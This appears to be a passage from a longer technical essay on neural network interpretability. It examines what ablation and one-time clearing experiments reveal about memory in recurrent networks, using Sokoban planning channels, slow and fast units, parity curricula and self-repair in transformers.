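When researchers cleared Mamba's slow channels, the model couldn't go back and read the first item again. A network that plays a board game, by contrast, sees the whole board before every move, so it never has to remember where the pieces are. Memory can still save it from working out the same plan repeatedly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) identified the channels in which a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban keeps its planned moves. Clearing those channels reduced the number of puzzles it solved by more than half.

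### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The player can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels here have four boxes on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall. In training, the network loses 0.1 points per move and gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing. In tests, it has 120 moves to solve each level.

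The network has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each. *Trained learned planners*, the published collection of its weights, gives its size as 1,285,125 parameters. Each channel is a map of the board with one value per square. The layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, around every square. Before each move, the network runs its three layers three times, and the third layer's output feeds back into the first. Each convolution carries information only one square further, so a long route across the board takes several passes to work out.

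The intact network uses what it has worked out earlier. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) presented the starting position six extra times before letting the network move, and the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose from 76.6 to 81.3 percent. The input was identical each time, so the improvement had to come from the hidden state.

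The network also gains planning time by itself, because it often makes the player walk in circles before pushing a box. The plans that the researchers decoded from its hidden state changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times.

### Path channels

In a path channel, a strong activation at a square means the player will push a box from that square in the channel's direction. If a "right" channel is active at three neighbouring squares and a "down" channel at the next one, the plan is to push the box right three times and then down. Other path channels represent the player's own movements in the same way. Some channels signal with strongly negative values, and in many the activations are shifted a square or two from the matching squares on the real board.

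Taufeeque and colleagues found these meanings by comparing each channel's activations with the current board and with the moves the network went on to make. A regression on both predicted the activations of the box-movement channels with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 for the current board alone. For channels that mark objects such as targets, the two figures were 0.77 and 0.71, so most of what those channels contain is visible on the board.

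Counting the entries in their channel list gives the following groups:

| Kind of channel | Number | What its activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which the player will push a box in one direction |
| Player movement | 10 | squares from which the player will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | the move the network is about to make |
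| Objects | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| Uninterpreted | 21 | no clear meaning |

The first three groups have 59 channels in total and the other three have 37, the same sizes as the path and non-path groups in the clearing experiment.

Earlier work had decoded plans from combinations of many channels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* did so for a network of the same design and found that the plans influence which action the network selects. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, that predicted the direction of box pushes up to 50 moves ahead with over 90 percent accuracy.

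They then edited the hidden state so that a probe would read a different direction for a box. The network pushed the box in the new direction in 49 percent of cases. The figure was 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box.

The edits show that the activations steer the player, but this would also be true if the network recomputed the whole plan before every move and stored nothing between moves.

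### Remembering or recomputing

Taufeeque and colleagues tested for storage with a single-step cache ablation, which sets a channel's stored value to zero just before an update. The network can then refill the channel from the current board and the unablated channels.

Suppose the network's plan is to push a box right three times and then down four times, and the researchers clear the path channels after the first push. Clearing does no harm if the network can recompute the remaining six pushes from the board before its next move. Otherwise, the network has to move with an unfinished plan and may push the box into a corner.

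Permanently silencing a channel can't show whether the network needs it to store information for a long time or only for an instant. Four of the next-action channels, one for each direction, spread their signal over the whole board just before the network chooses its move. Without the "up" channel, the player might never go up, and the network would fail most levels even though that channel needs to hold its value only for an instant. If the channel is cleared instead, it fills up again before the network has to choose.

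Ablating a channel and clearing its stored values can have very different effects, as one of the object channels shows. Taufeeque and colleagues found that ablating channel 10 of the second layer changed the outcome on 18 of 20 levels, and they call the channel very important. It seems to belong to the non-path group, and clearing the stored values of all 37 channels in that group reduced the number of solved levels by only about a tenth. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a changed level isn't necessarily a failed one. Still, a channel that mostly marks boxes and targets can be essential to the network without having to store anything, because the next image shows the boxes and targets again.

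### The solve rates

The researchers cleared three sets of channels on medium-difficulty levels. They report each result as a percentage drop from the intact network's solve rate. Elsewhere in the paper, a drop of 100 percent means the network solved no levels, so the drops are proportions of the intact rate, not percentage points. The last column applies them to the intact network's solve rate of 76.6 percent.

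| Channels cleared | Number | Drop in solve rate | Levels solved (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-path | 37 | 10.5% | about 69% |
| Random path | 37 | 41.3% | about 45% |
| All path | 59 | 57.6% | about 32% |

There are more path channels than non-path channels, so the second row allows a comparison with equal numbers cleared. Clearing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing 37 non-path channels.

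The network evidently can't rebuild a plan fast enough. On one 20-by-20 level, its plan had grown only 7 to 10 squares out from the box and the target after four steps, so the network would need more than one move to restore a long route.

The labels may depend partly on the result. The channel list describes the 21 uninterpreted channels as having no clear meaning and as "not very useful". If the researchers tried harder to interpret channels whose removal changed the network's play, the non-path group would contain many channels that hardly matter for any purpose. Comparing the path channels with equally active non-path channels would reduce this problem.

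The average drop of 41.3 percent from clearing 37 random path channels doesn't show whether a few of the 59 channels hold most of the plan or many share it. If every channel contributed equally, clearing 37 would cause a drop of $57.6 \times 37/59$, or about 36 percent, which is not far from the measured value. If a single channel caused the entire loss, a random 37 would include it 63 percent of the time, and the average drop would again be about 36 percent. The published table doesn't give the spread between random draws. Clearing the 59 channels one at a time would show whether any single channel is critical.

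Other observations also suggest redundancy. Six channels represent downward box pushes and six represent pushes to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that ablating one channel that represents distant moves in several directions only made solutions slightly longer on some levels. In the English LSTM, by contrast, removing one number unit brought accuracy close to chance.

The drop after clearing all path channels measures how much this network had come to rely on its stored plan, not how much memory Sokoban requires. A network trained on the same game without recurrent memory solved 59.4 percent of medium levels, while this one solved only about 32 percent after the clearing.

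### The plan is not in the cells

The Sokoban network depends more on its hidden state than on its cell state or forget gate. When the researchers replaced the hidden state with its mean on the first pass of every move, in all three layers, the network solved no puzzles. The same treatment lowered the solve rate by 21.3 percent for the cell state and by 2.7 percent for the forget gate. Looking for the plan in the memory cells and ranking channels by their forget gates, as someone who knew only the LSTM language models would do, would have failed here.

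The last figure is an overestimate of memory's role, because replacing the hidden state of every channel also disrupts how the network calculates the current move. The small effect of the forget gate is more informative. Most of what the network carries from one pass to the next goes through the recurrent kernels, which read the old hidden state and write its contents into the new one. The forget gate mattered only for building up the next action.

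### Short-term and long-term channels

Some squares appear in a plan twice. The player may have to push a box right from a square in three moves and push a box down from it thirty moves later. If one set of channels held both pushes, the plan would contain two contradictory directions for that square.

The network's short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and its long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another until only the strongest remains active. The long-term channels aren't involved in this inhibition, so they can hold a later push without interfering with the next one. Once the player has made the first push, the activation for the second passes from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

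The transfer is clearer in some channels than in others. In one long-term channel for downward pushes, the activation fades as other channels begin to represent the same moves. In a long-term channel for upward pushes, the activation remains after the short-term channels become active, which looks more like copying than transfer.

The division into long-term and short-term channels is based mainly on decoding. The researchers marked eight of the movement channels as long-term by hand. They also wrote an automatic test that labels a channel long-term if it predicts moves 10 to 50 steps away very accurately and predicts moves 50 steps away better than the next move. They ran the test on the main network and four others trained from different random starting weights. In each network, it labeled two to five channels as long-term and 26 to 33 as short-term.

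"Long-term" here describes how far ahead a planned move lies, not how long the channel has held it. A push planned 40 moves ahead might stay in a long-term channel for 30 moves, or the network might keep recomputing it. The clearing results don't show which happens, because the table combines both kinds of channel. Clearing only the long-term channels would be a good test. If they store distant moves, the network should make its next few moves normally and go wrong later, when it needs the part of the plan that was cleared.

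One intervention does affect long-term and short-term channels differently. When a planned path runs into a wall, a negative activation appears there and spreads back along the path, erasing it. The slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* show that removing the negative activations makes the player ignore the wall. The paper reports that making them positive protected the neighbouring part of the plan in 85 percent of cases in long-term channels but only 49 percent in short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that negative values in short-term channels also play a role in the competition between directions and help the player avoid traps.

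### What the kernels add

The researchers read the weights to work out how the plan grows. Kernels within a path channel's direction extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, while weaker kernels add turns. The researchers found the same pattern in the four additional networks. They also inferred the inhibition between directions from the weights, and an ablation supports this. On a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one, but both stayed active after the researchers zeroed the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" channels.

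Strengthening the kernels had the opposite effect of an ablation. On zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, the network failed because the activations faded as the path grew longer. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. With a larger factor, the plan could get stuck on a wrong route, and the activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic.

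## Built-in slow neurons, and memory held by the connections

In the Sokoban network, most of the plan passed from one step to the next through the connections between channels, even though every channel had its own memory cell. These two ways of remembering are easier to tell apart in a simpler kind of network that researchers use to model the brain. Its units, which they call neurons, have no gates. Each has a time constant, a number that sets how fast its activity fades without input. In *Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity*, Kurikawa (2025) made some units ten times slower than the rest before training, then silenced units of both kinds.

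### Slow and fast units in one network

The network has 200 recurrent units, 160 with a time constant of 1 and 40 with a time constant of 10. The activity $x_i$ of unit $i$ follows

$$\tau_i \frac{dx_i}{dt} = \tanh(u_i) - x_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the time constant and $u_i$ is the sum of everything the unit receives from other units and from outside, plus a bias. If $u_i$ is zero, the activity decays exponentially, like a stored value under a constant forget gate. After 10 units of time, a slow unit retains 37 percent of its activity and a fast one less than 0.01 percent.

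In each trial, the network receives a context cue and then two sensory cues, one after the other. If the sensory cues match, it must respond on output 1 in the first context and on output 2 in the second. It has to remember the context and the first sensory cue until the second one arrives. Kurikawa trained 20 networks for each setting of the slow time constant, and values around 10 worked best. When all units had a time constant of 1, no network learned the task within the limit of 2,000 passes through the training data.

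To measure how strongly a unit encodes the context, he averaged its activity over the trials of each context and took the largest difference between the two averages at any moment. This difference averaged about 0.8 for fast units and 0.5 for slow ones. Fast units also encoded the sensory cues and the decision more strongly than slow units did.

Kurikawa then set ten randomly chosen slow units to zero throughout the task, and separately did the same with ten fast ones. The mean squared error, below 0.01 in the intact networks, rose more without the slow units in every network tested. Kurikawa plots the errors after silencing but doesn't give their values or the number of networks tested. By chance alone, all the networks would show this result one time in 32 if there were five of them, and about one time in 1,000 if there were ten.

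Selection noise can't explain the result, because the time constants were fixed before training. But ten units are a quarter of the slow group and only a sixteenth of the fast group. If the two groups were equally important overall, and the units within each group contributed equally, silencing ten slow units would do four times as much damage as silencing ten fast ones. The experiment shows that a typical slow unit matters more than a typical fast one, but the fast group could still matter more overall.

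### Why strong encoding and large damage can come apart

The encoding measure scores each unit at the time it encodes the context best, which for a fast unit is probably while the cue is still on. Suppose that in one context a cue holds $\tanh(u_i)$ at 1 for five units of time, and that $\tanh(u_i)$ is otherwise zero. A fast unit reaches 0.99 and a slow one only 0.39, so the fast unit seems to encode the context far better. Ten units of time after the cue ends, the fast unit has decayed almost to zero while the slow one is still at 0.14, so only the slow unit can supply the context if the network needs it then.

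Measuring the difference just before the second sensory cue would make the comparison fairer. Even then, the two rankings could differ. The network may not use a unit that encodes the context strongly, and a group of 160 fast units can compensate for losing ten more easily than a group of 40 slow units can.

Kurikawa concludes that fast units encode a signal and pass it to slow units, which maintain it. The silencing experiment doesn't test that order, but clearing the slow units once, at different times after the context cue, would.

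### A tenfold difference that nearly disappears

A unit's time constant needn't match the timescale of its activity in the network. Kurikawa measured that timescale by correlating each unit's activity with its own activity some time later (the autocorrelation) and fitting an exponential curve to the fall in correlation as the interval grows. The measured timescales averaged about 38 for slow units and 23 for fast ones, a ratio of about 1.7, although the time constants differed tenfold. The paper later gives 59 for slow units at the same setting, without explaining the discrepancy, but even that is only 2.6 times the value for fast units.

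A unit with a time constant of 1 can have a measured timescale of 23 only if its input changes slowly. Kurikawa attributes much of this to the task, which keeps the context the same for a whole trial. A fast unit that receives a steady context signal will also be steady, but it would forget the context almost immediately if the signal stopped.

So ranking units by measured timescale could mix the two groups, even though their time constants differ tenfold. Ranking by time constant would separate the groups perfectly, but would miss any memory held by the connections. It also assumes that the slow units hold the memory, and whether they do depends on how the network was trained.

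### The same task with and without slow units

In *Emergent mechanisms for long timescales depend on training curriculum and affect performance* (Khajehabdollahi, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023), the networks had 500 units, and training could adjust each unit's time constant, $\tau$, as well as the weights. At every step, a unit keeps a share $1 - 1/\tau$ of its old activity. At the minimum, $\tau = 1$, it keeps none, so any memory has to come from the connections.

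The networks read a stream of zeros and ones. In one task, they had to report at every step whether the last $N$ digits contained an odd number of ones (their parity). In the other, they had to report whether the current digit matched the one $N - 1$ steps earlier. Training directly on values of $N$ above 10 mostly failed. *Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar problem with another memory task. Networks trained on the full version always answered "null", but they could learn versions with short delays or few symbols.

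The researchers therefore started at $N = 2$ and raised $N$ by one whenever accuracy reached 98 percent. They compared two versions of this curriculum. In the single-head version, the network only had to solve the task for the current $N$. In the multi-head version, it gained a new output for each $N$ and had to keep solving the task for all earlier values of $N$.

| | Single-head | Multi-head |
|---|---|---|
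| Largest $N$ reached reliably, parity | about 35 | at least 100 |
| Largest $N$ reached reliably, matching | about 90 | at least 100 |
| Average time constant as $N$ grows | rises | falls towards 1 |
| Parity with all time constants fixed at 1 | much worse | as good as with trained ones |

Both kinds of network became slower as a whole when $N$ grew. Khajehabdollahi and colleagues measured this while feeding the networks random digits, which are uncorrelated from one step to the next, so slow input can't have caused the long timescales. In the multi-head networks, the connections must have produced them.

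The parity task itself suggests why multi-head training needs no slow units. Let $p_k(t)$ be the parity of the last $k$ digits at step $t$, and let $x_{t+1}$ be the next digit. Then

$$p_{k+1}(t+1) = x_{t+1} \oplus p_k(t)$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the last two digits are 1 and 1, their parity is 0. When another 1 arrives, the parity of the last three digits is $1 \oplus 0 = 1$. Each answer can thus be calculated from the new digit and the previous step's answer for a shorter stretch. A multi-head network has to produce all these shorter answers anyway, so learning the task for $N + 1$ takes only one more link in the chain.

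Each link in such a chain must discard its old value at every step, and a larger time constant would blur successive values together. Consistent with this, multi-head networks performed much worse when the researchers fixed all time constants at 2 or more, and when each digit was shown for $k$ steps, the trained time constants settled close to $k$. Neither result proves that the networks use this particular chain.

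### Silencing the slowest and the fastest units

At $N = 30$, the researchers compared removing the 20 units with the longest time constants to removing the 20 with the shortest. They removed a unit by setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. According to the paper's appendix, they did this one unit at a time. In single-head networks, removing slow units lowered accuracy much more than removing fast ones. In multi-head networks, removing fast units lowered it more. For small $N$, no removal lowered accuracy by more than 1 percent. The paper shows the larger drops only in a plot, for four networks per curriculum.

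Someone searching for the slowest units would therefore find important ones after one kind of training and comparatively unimportant ones after the other, even with the same task and architecture. The 20 slowest units also differed in speed, with an average time constant of 5.28 in single-head networks and 1.95 in multi-head ones.

Even a time constant of 5.28 is short for this task, because a unit with it keeps 81 percent of its activity per step and about 0.2 percent after 30 steps. The slow units of single-head networks can't hold a digit that long alone either, so they must work with the connections.

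Losing a slow unit may also disturb the rest of the network. Single-head networks develop strong negative weights, which keep their activity stable. When Khajehabdollahi and colleagues weakened these weights by at most 10 percent, the activity exploded. Deleting a slow unit removes whatever inhibition it supplied, so part of the damage may come from instability rather than forgetting. Mean replacement would show how much of the damage comes from instability.

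The researchers also added random noise to all the recurrent weights or all the time constants. Multi-head networks lost less accuracy than single-head ones at intermediate noise levels, while very strong noise affected both alike. The p-values for some of these differences, as low as $10^{-50}$, overstate the evidence because the tests treat ten perturbations of each of four networks as independent samples.

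### Networks built as a chain

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, built a chain of modules into the architecture, one for each value of $N$. Each module had 5 to 20 units and received the current digit and the activity of the module before it. When the network had learned the task for one $N$, they froze its existing modules and added a new one, initialized as a copy of the last.

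With at least ten units per module, these networks solved the parity task for one new $N$ after every pass through the training data, and one reached $N = 200$ before the researchers stopped it. The trained time constants stayed about the same from module to module while the measured timescales grew with $N$, so the longer memory again came from the connections.

To find out which connections mattered, Hamidi and colleagues copied either the weights between modules or the weights inside them unchanged into every new module, and trained only the other set. Networks couldn't solve the task for any $N$ from 3 upwards when the weights between modules were frozen. When the weights inside modules were frozen instead, networks with five units per module still reached about $N = 15$, and those with ten did as well as fully trained ones. So each new module had to learn its connections from the previous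 one, but could largely reuse the weights inside earlier modules.

Noise in the connections between modules did more damage than the same amount of noise inside them, and later modules were affected most because they received the errors of all the earlier ones. Damage to the module for $N = 5$ can therefore cause the module for $N = 30$ to fail.

Modular networks were also more sensitive than ordinary ones to noise in their time constants, although they didn't lengthen those constants to remember for longer. The noise could only increase a time constant, which probably mixed old digits into new ones and disrupted the handover. Even if changing a unit's speed does a lot of damage, that doesn't show that the network stores its memory in slow units.

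### Slow points and limit cycles

The connections can also keep time in networks where every unit has the same time constant. In the main task of *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025), the network receives one of two cues, waits, and then responds on the matching output. Every unit in the paper's low-rank networks had a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Some of these networks had to wait 150 milliseconds before responding, by which time a unit on its own would have lost all but a few ten-millionths of its activity. The preprint reports on more than 35,000 trained networks, and the published version on about 80,000.

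The networks solved such tasks by activating units one after another. The activities of all units can be treated as one point that moves as the network runs, and this motion produced the sequences. In some networks, the point drifted through a region where it moved very slowly, called a slow-point manifold. In others, it travelled around a closed loop that attracts nearby points, called a limit cycle.

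A single equation shows how a slow region can produce a long delay without a slow unit:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 + r$$

Time is in multiples of the time constant. Starting from $x = 0$, the value grows at the rate $r$ at first, then faster and faster, and reaches infinity at time $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$. This delay is about 10 time constants with $r = 0.025$ and about 100 with $r = 0.00025$. *A ghost mechanism* (2025), which introduced this model of learning, also reports slow points of this kind in networks trained to compare two cues separated by a delay.

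Kurtkaya and colleagues represent the limit cycle as a point that goes around a circle $r$ times per unit of time. The network responds once the point has completed half a turn, so a delay of 100 needs $r = 0.005$. During the trial, a limit cycle and a slow-point manifold can look the same. After the trial, the limit cycle repeats the same sequence, whereas a network with a slow-point manifold settles into constant activity.

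Longer delays and larger learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each training step, favoured limit cycles. In the simple models, doubling a long delay reduces the largest workable learning rate by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points but only 4 to 8 for limit cycles. A small change to the task, requiring the networks to stop responding after a set time, eliminated the slow-point solutions. Some networks moved from a slow-point manifold to a limit cycle during training, so an ablation result may depend on when training stopped.

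### Four units that take turns

A very small network shows what ablation would find if memory moved from unit to unit. Units A, B, C and D form a ring, and at each step every unit passes its value to the next one and keeps nothing. An item, +1 or −1, enters at A:

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | item | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | item | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | item | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | item |
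| 4 | item | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ring holds the item forever, and the four values always sum to it. But each unit keeps its value for only one step, so ranking units by time constant or forget gate would put all four at the bottom. Swapping the earlier context would also make them look fast, because the difference in A disappears after one step, although it returns three steps later.

Silencing B permanently destroys the item at step 1, and silencing D destroys it at step 3. Losing any one unit therefore breaks the memory, and silencing all four does no more lasting damage than silencing one. A search that removed units one at a time would correctly identify four critical units, but it would be wrong to conclude that each unit stores the item throughout or that the network has four copies.

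Clearing a unit just once gives a different result. Clearing A erases the item at steps 0, 4 and 8 but has no effect at the steps in between. A researcher who cleared A at one random step would have a three in four chance of concluding that A plays no part in the memory. Repeating the test at every step would reveal the rotation, because a different unit would matter each time.

The random-unit control also gets harder to interpret as the chain grows. If the four units belong to a network of 128, a random set of five includes at least one of them 15 percent of the time. If a chain of 100 units carries the item through a network of 500, a random set of five breaks the chain 67 percent of the time. Random removals would then do almost as much damage as targeted ones. That usually suggests a distributed code, even though removing a single unit from the chain is enough to break it.

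Trained networks are unlikely to be as fragile as this ring. If ten units share each position in the chain, losing one weakens the signal by only a tenth, and the next group may restore it to full strength. A limit cycle can also bring slightly disturbed activity back to the loop. In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, Jarne and Laje (2019) damaged the connections of small networks trained on timing, logic and one-bit memory tasks, and performance declined gradually. They also found that different networks solved the same task with different dynamics, so the units that matter in one trained network may have no counterpart in another.

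## What ablation misses and what it exaggerates

Ablation can exaggerate a unit's role or miss it entirely. In the ring of four units, removing any one destroys the memory, so each appears to hold all of it. If a network instead kept two complete copies of an item, removing either one would leave the memory intact, so neither would appear to matter.

### When one unit is enough, and when it takes two

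Suppose a task depends only on units A and B, and performance runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). In one network either unit alone is enough, while in another the task requires both.

| | Either unit is enough | The task requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Performance with only one | 1 | 0 |
| Performance with both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
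| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Either network can lose at most 1, but the losses from removing each unit separately add up to 0 when either unit is enough for the task, and to 2 when the task requires both.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total so that the shares always add up. Start with every unit disabled, switch the units on one after another, and note how much performance rises with each. Then average over all possible orders:

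$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, $S$ contains the units already on when unit $i$ is added, and $v(S)$ is the performance when only the units in $S$ work. In the network where either unit is enough, the first unit added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. In the network that needs both, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each unit's average contribution is one half in both networks.

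*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* describes this treatment of lesions as a game between the parts of a system. As the example shows, the shares alone can't show whether two units are spare copies or work together. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, therefore also calculate the interaction between two elements, which is their joint contribution minus what each contributes when the other is disabled. This gives $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ if either unit is enough and $1 - 0 - 0 = +1$ if the task requires both.

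A Shapley value also doesn't show when a unit contributes, as *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* points out. Each unit in the ring gets one quarter, the same as if the network held four full copies, unless researchers clear the units at individual time steps and calculate separate values for each step.

The main obstacle is the number of tests. A network of $n$ units has $2^n$ combinations of active and silenced units, which is 524,288 for 19 units and about $10^{391}$ for the 1,300 units of the English LSTM. Researchers instead sample orders in which to switch the units on, but 1,000 orders would still require 1.3 million tests of that LSTM, a thousand times as many as silencing each unit once. On average, half of the other units would be off when a given unit is switched on. The network would probably fail at everything in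 that state, so researchers would learn little about memory from most of the tests.

Applying the method to a few candidate units and leaving the rest of the network intact would be more practical. Ten units have only 1,024 combinations to test. The values would show how much each unit contributes to the loss from removing all ten, but would not reveal a spare copy elsewhere in the network.

### Looking for the spare copy

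Ablating one unit at a time can't distinguish a useless unit from a spare copy that has no effect until the main one is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that other measurements of single components in the intact model, such as activity and gradients, can fail in the same way. For example, *PerfMamba* (2025) infers redundancy from numbers in Mamba's state that show little activity on most inputs. Such a number might be useless, but it could also be a dormant copy or needed only rarely.

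As a remedy, *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes removing the known components, silencing each of the others again, and ranking them by how much their effect has grown. The paper tests this on the three attention heads that normally supply the right name in GPT-2 small. Removing them lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight known backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

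Ranking by growth identified the backups with a score of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single removals. The search depended on removing the right heads first. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score was about 0.40, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

For the English LSTM, this would mean silencing unit 776 and retesting the other 1,299 units, much like re-ranking the Italian units after each removal. Ranking units by how much the effect of ablating them grows would also separate backups from units that mattered all along, but the search could still miss two units that can fully replace each other.

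### Compensation in the same pass

Even when a network has no spare copy of a component, removing that component may change how the rest of the network behaves, and some of those changes may offset the damage. This can happen without retraining because the other components compute their values from altered input.

Researchers can measure the offset in a transformer because each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to calculate a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. They can calculate how much a layer directly adds to a logit and compare that with how far the logit falls when they remove the layer. If later layers build on the removed layer's output, the fall should be larger than the direct contribution.

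McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that removing a layer's output usually lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer, and some later layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so removing a direct contribution of 2.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

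This model compensated for ablation even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, so compensation doesn't require dropout. An earlier explanation was that dropout teaches networks to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the result to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30 percent of the compensation came from normalization, a step in which the model divides the running total by that total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger, and the logit partly recovers even though no other head has compensated for the loss.

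### Backup or counterweight?

The remaining compensation might not come from backups either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of only deleting their signal, the researchers varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed roughly a straight line:

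$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma_r$ sets how strongly the component follows the signal. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ acts as a counterweight to the signal. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5, it contributes −0.3 in the intact model and +0.2 once the signal is neutral. The verdict regains 0.5 only because the component's steady opposition to the signal is gone.

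Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. This fits a steady response better than a backup that switches on only after a failure, which should give a flat line and then a jump. The evidence is limited to one kind of judgment, read at a single token, and to the name task in GPT-2 small.

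*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that several mechanisms act together. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Heads that normally suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this, and all other heads and layers accounted for 0.51. The remaining 0.14 is left for normalization. But the 0.51 is a net sum over many components, so it may include other components that normally suppress the answer as well as true backups.

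If silencing a slow unit does little harm, one possible reason is that a backup unit holds a second copy of the lost information. Another is that a counterweight, a unit that had been opposing the slow one, stops doing so. The distinction matters in a memory experiment because only the backup needs another source for the information.

### An untested question in recurrent networks

Nobody seems to have measured this kind of compensation in a recurrent network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven transformer families, even when nothing has been removed. Doubling a layer's output strengthened the cancellation, and deleting it could make the next layer restore some of it. They note that it is unknown whether state-space models develop this behaviour. GPT-2 compensates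 for missing heads without showing this cancellation, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't be the only cause of compensation.

The nearest experiment on recurrent components is *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), which tested models that combine attention with state-space or similar layers. It describes switching off one type of component and comparing the damage with matched random controls. Measuring total damage this way doesn't show whether the remaining components adjusted.

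The English LSTM would be a good model to study here because its upper layer feeds directly into the word scores, with no normalization in between. If researchers silence unit 776 only at the last word before the verb, the other units can't change in response, so the change in the scores is unit 776's direct contribution. If they silence it from the subject onwards, the other units can change in response at every word.

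Suppose silencing a unit at the last word lowers the plural verb's lead over the singular by 1.5, while silencing it throughout the sentence lowers the lead by only 0.9. In that case, the other units compensated for 0.6 of the loss over the course of the sentence. If the second figure were 2.0 instead, silencing the unit at earlier words would have caused a further loss of 0.5 through its effect on other units.

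### Damage that passes through other units

Such extra losses occur when a unit supports the memory without storing it. Syntax unit 1150, for example, has strong weights to the gates of the number units. Other units keep activity within a workable range, and removing one of them can disrupt the whole network.

Fakhar and Hilgetag removed neurons and connections from a 19-neuron network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection they tested. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections did almost no damage.

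Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One of the inputs excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that connection, it is selected over the other outputs, and the player stops moving. Removing the exciting input as well restores the score. The self-connection matters because it suppresses one output, but it would be easy to mistake for memory because it is recurrent and removing it does so much harm.

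Removing the exciting input alone changed little, so single removals did not reveal its role. Its Shapley value was strongly negative because the network did better without it in many combinations. This value led the researchers to the pair of connections, but they still had to examine the network's activity to understand what the pair did.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how misleading single removals can be in a system that engineers understand completely. They disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time and checked which video games it could still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some transistors, when removed, stopped only one game, so one might call them Donkey Kong or Space Invaders transistors. Jonas and Kording call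 this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add numbers, which the games use differently.

The memory studies have an advantage because testing with and without an attractor isolates one ability much better than starting a whole game does. But the same mistake is possible, because a unit needed only for the long-range task doesn't necessarily store information for a long time.

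### What further controls can rule out

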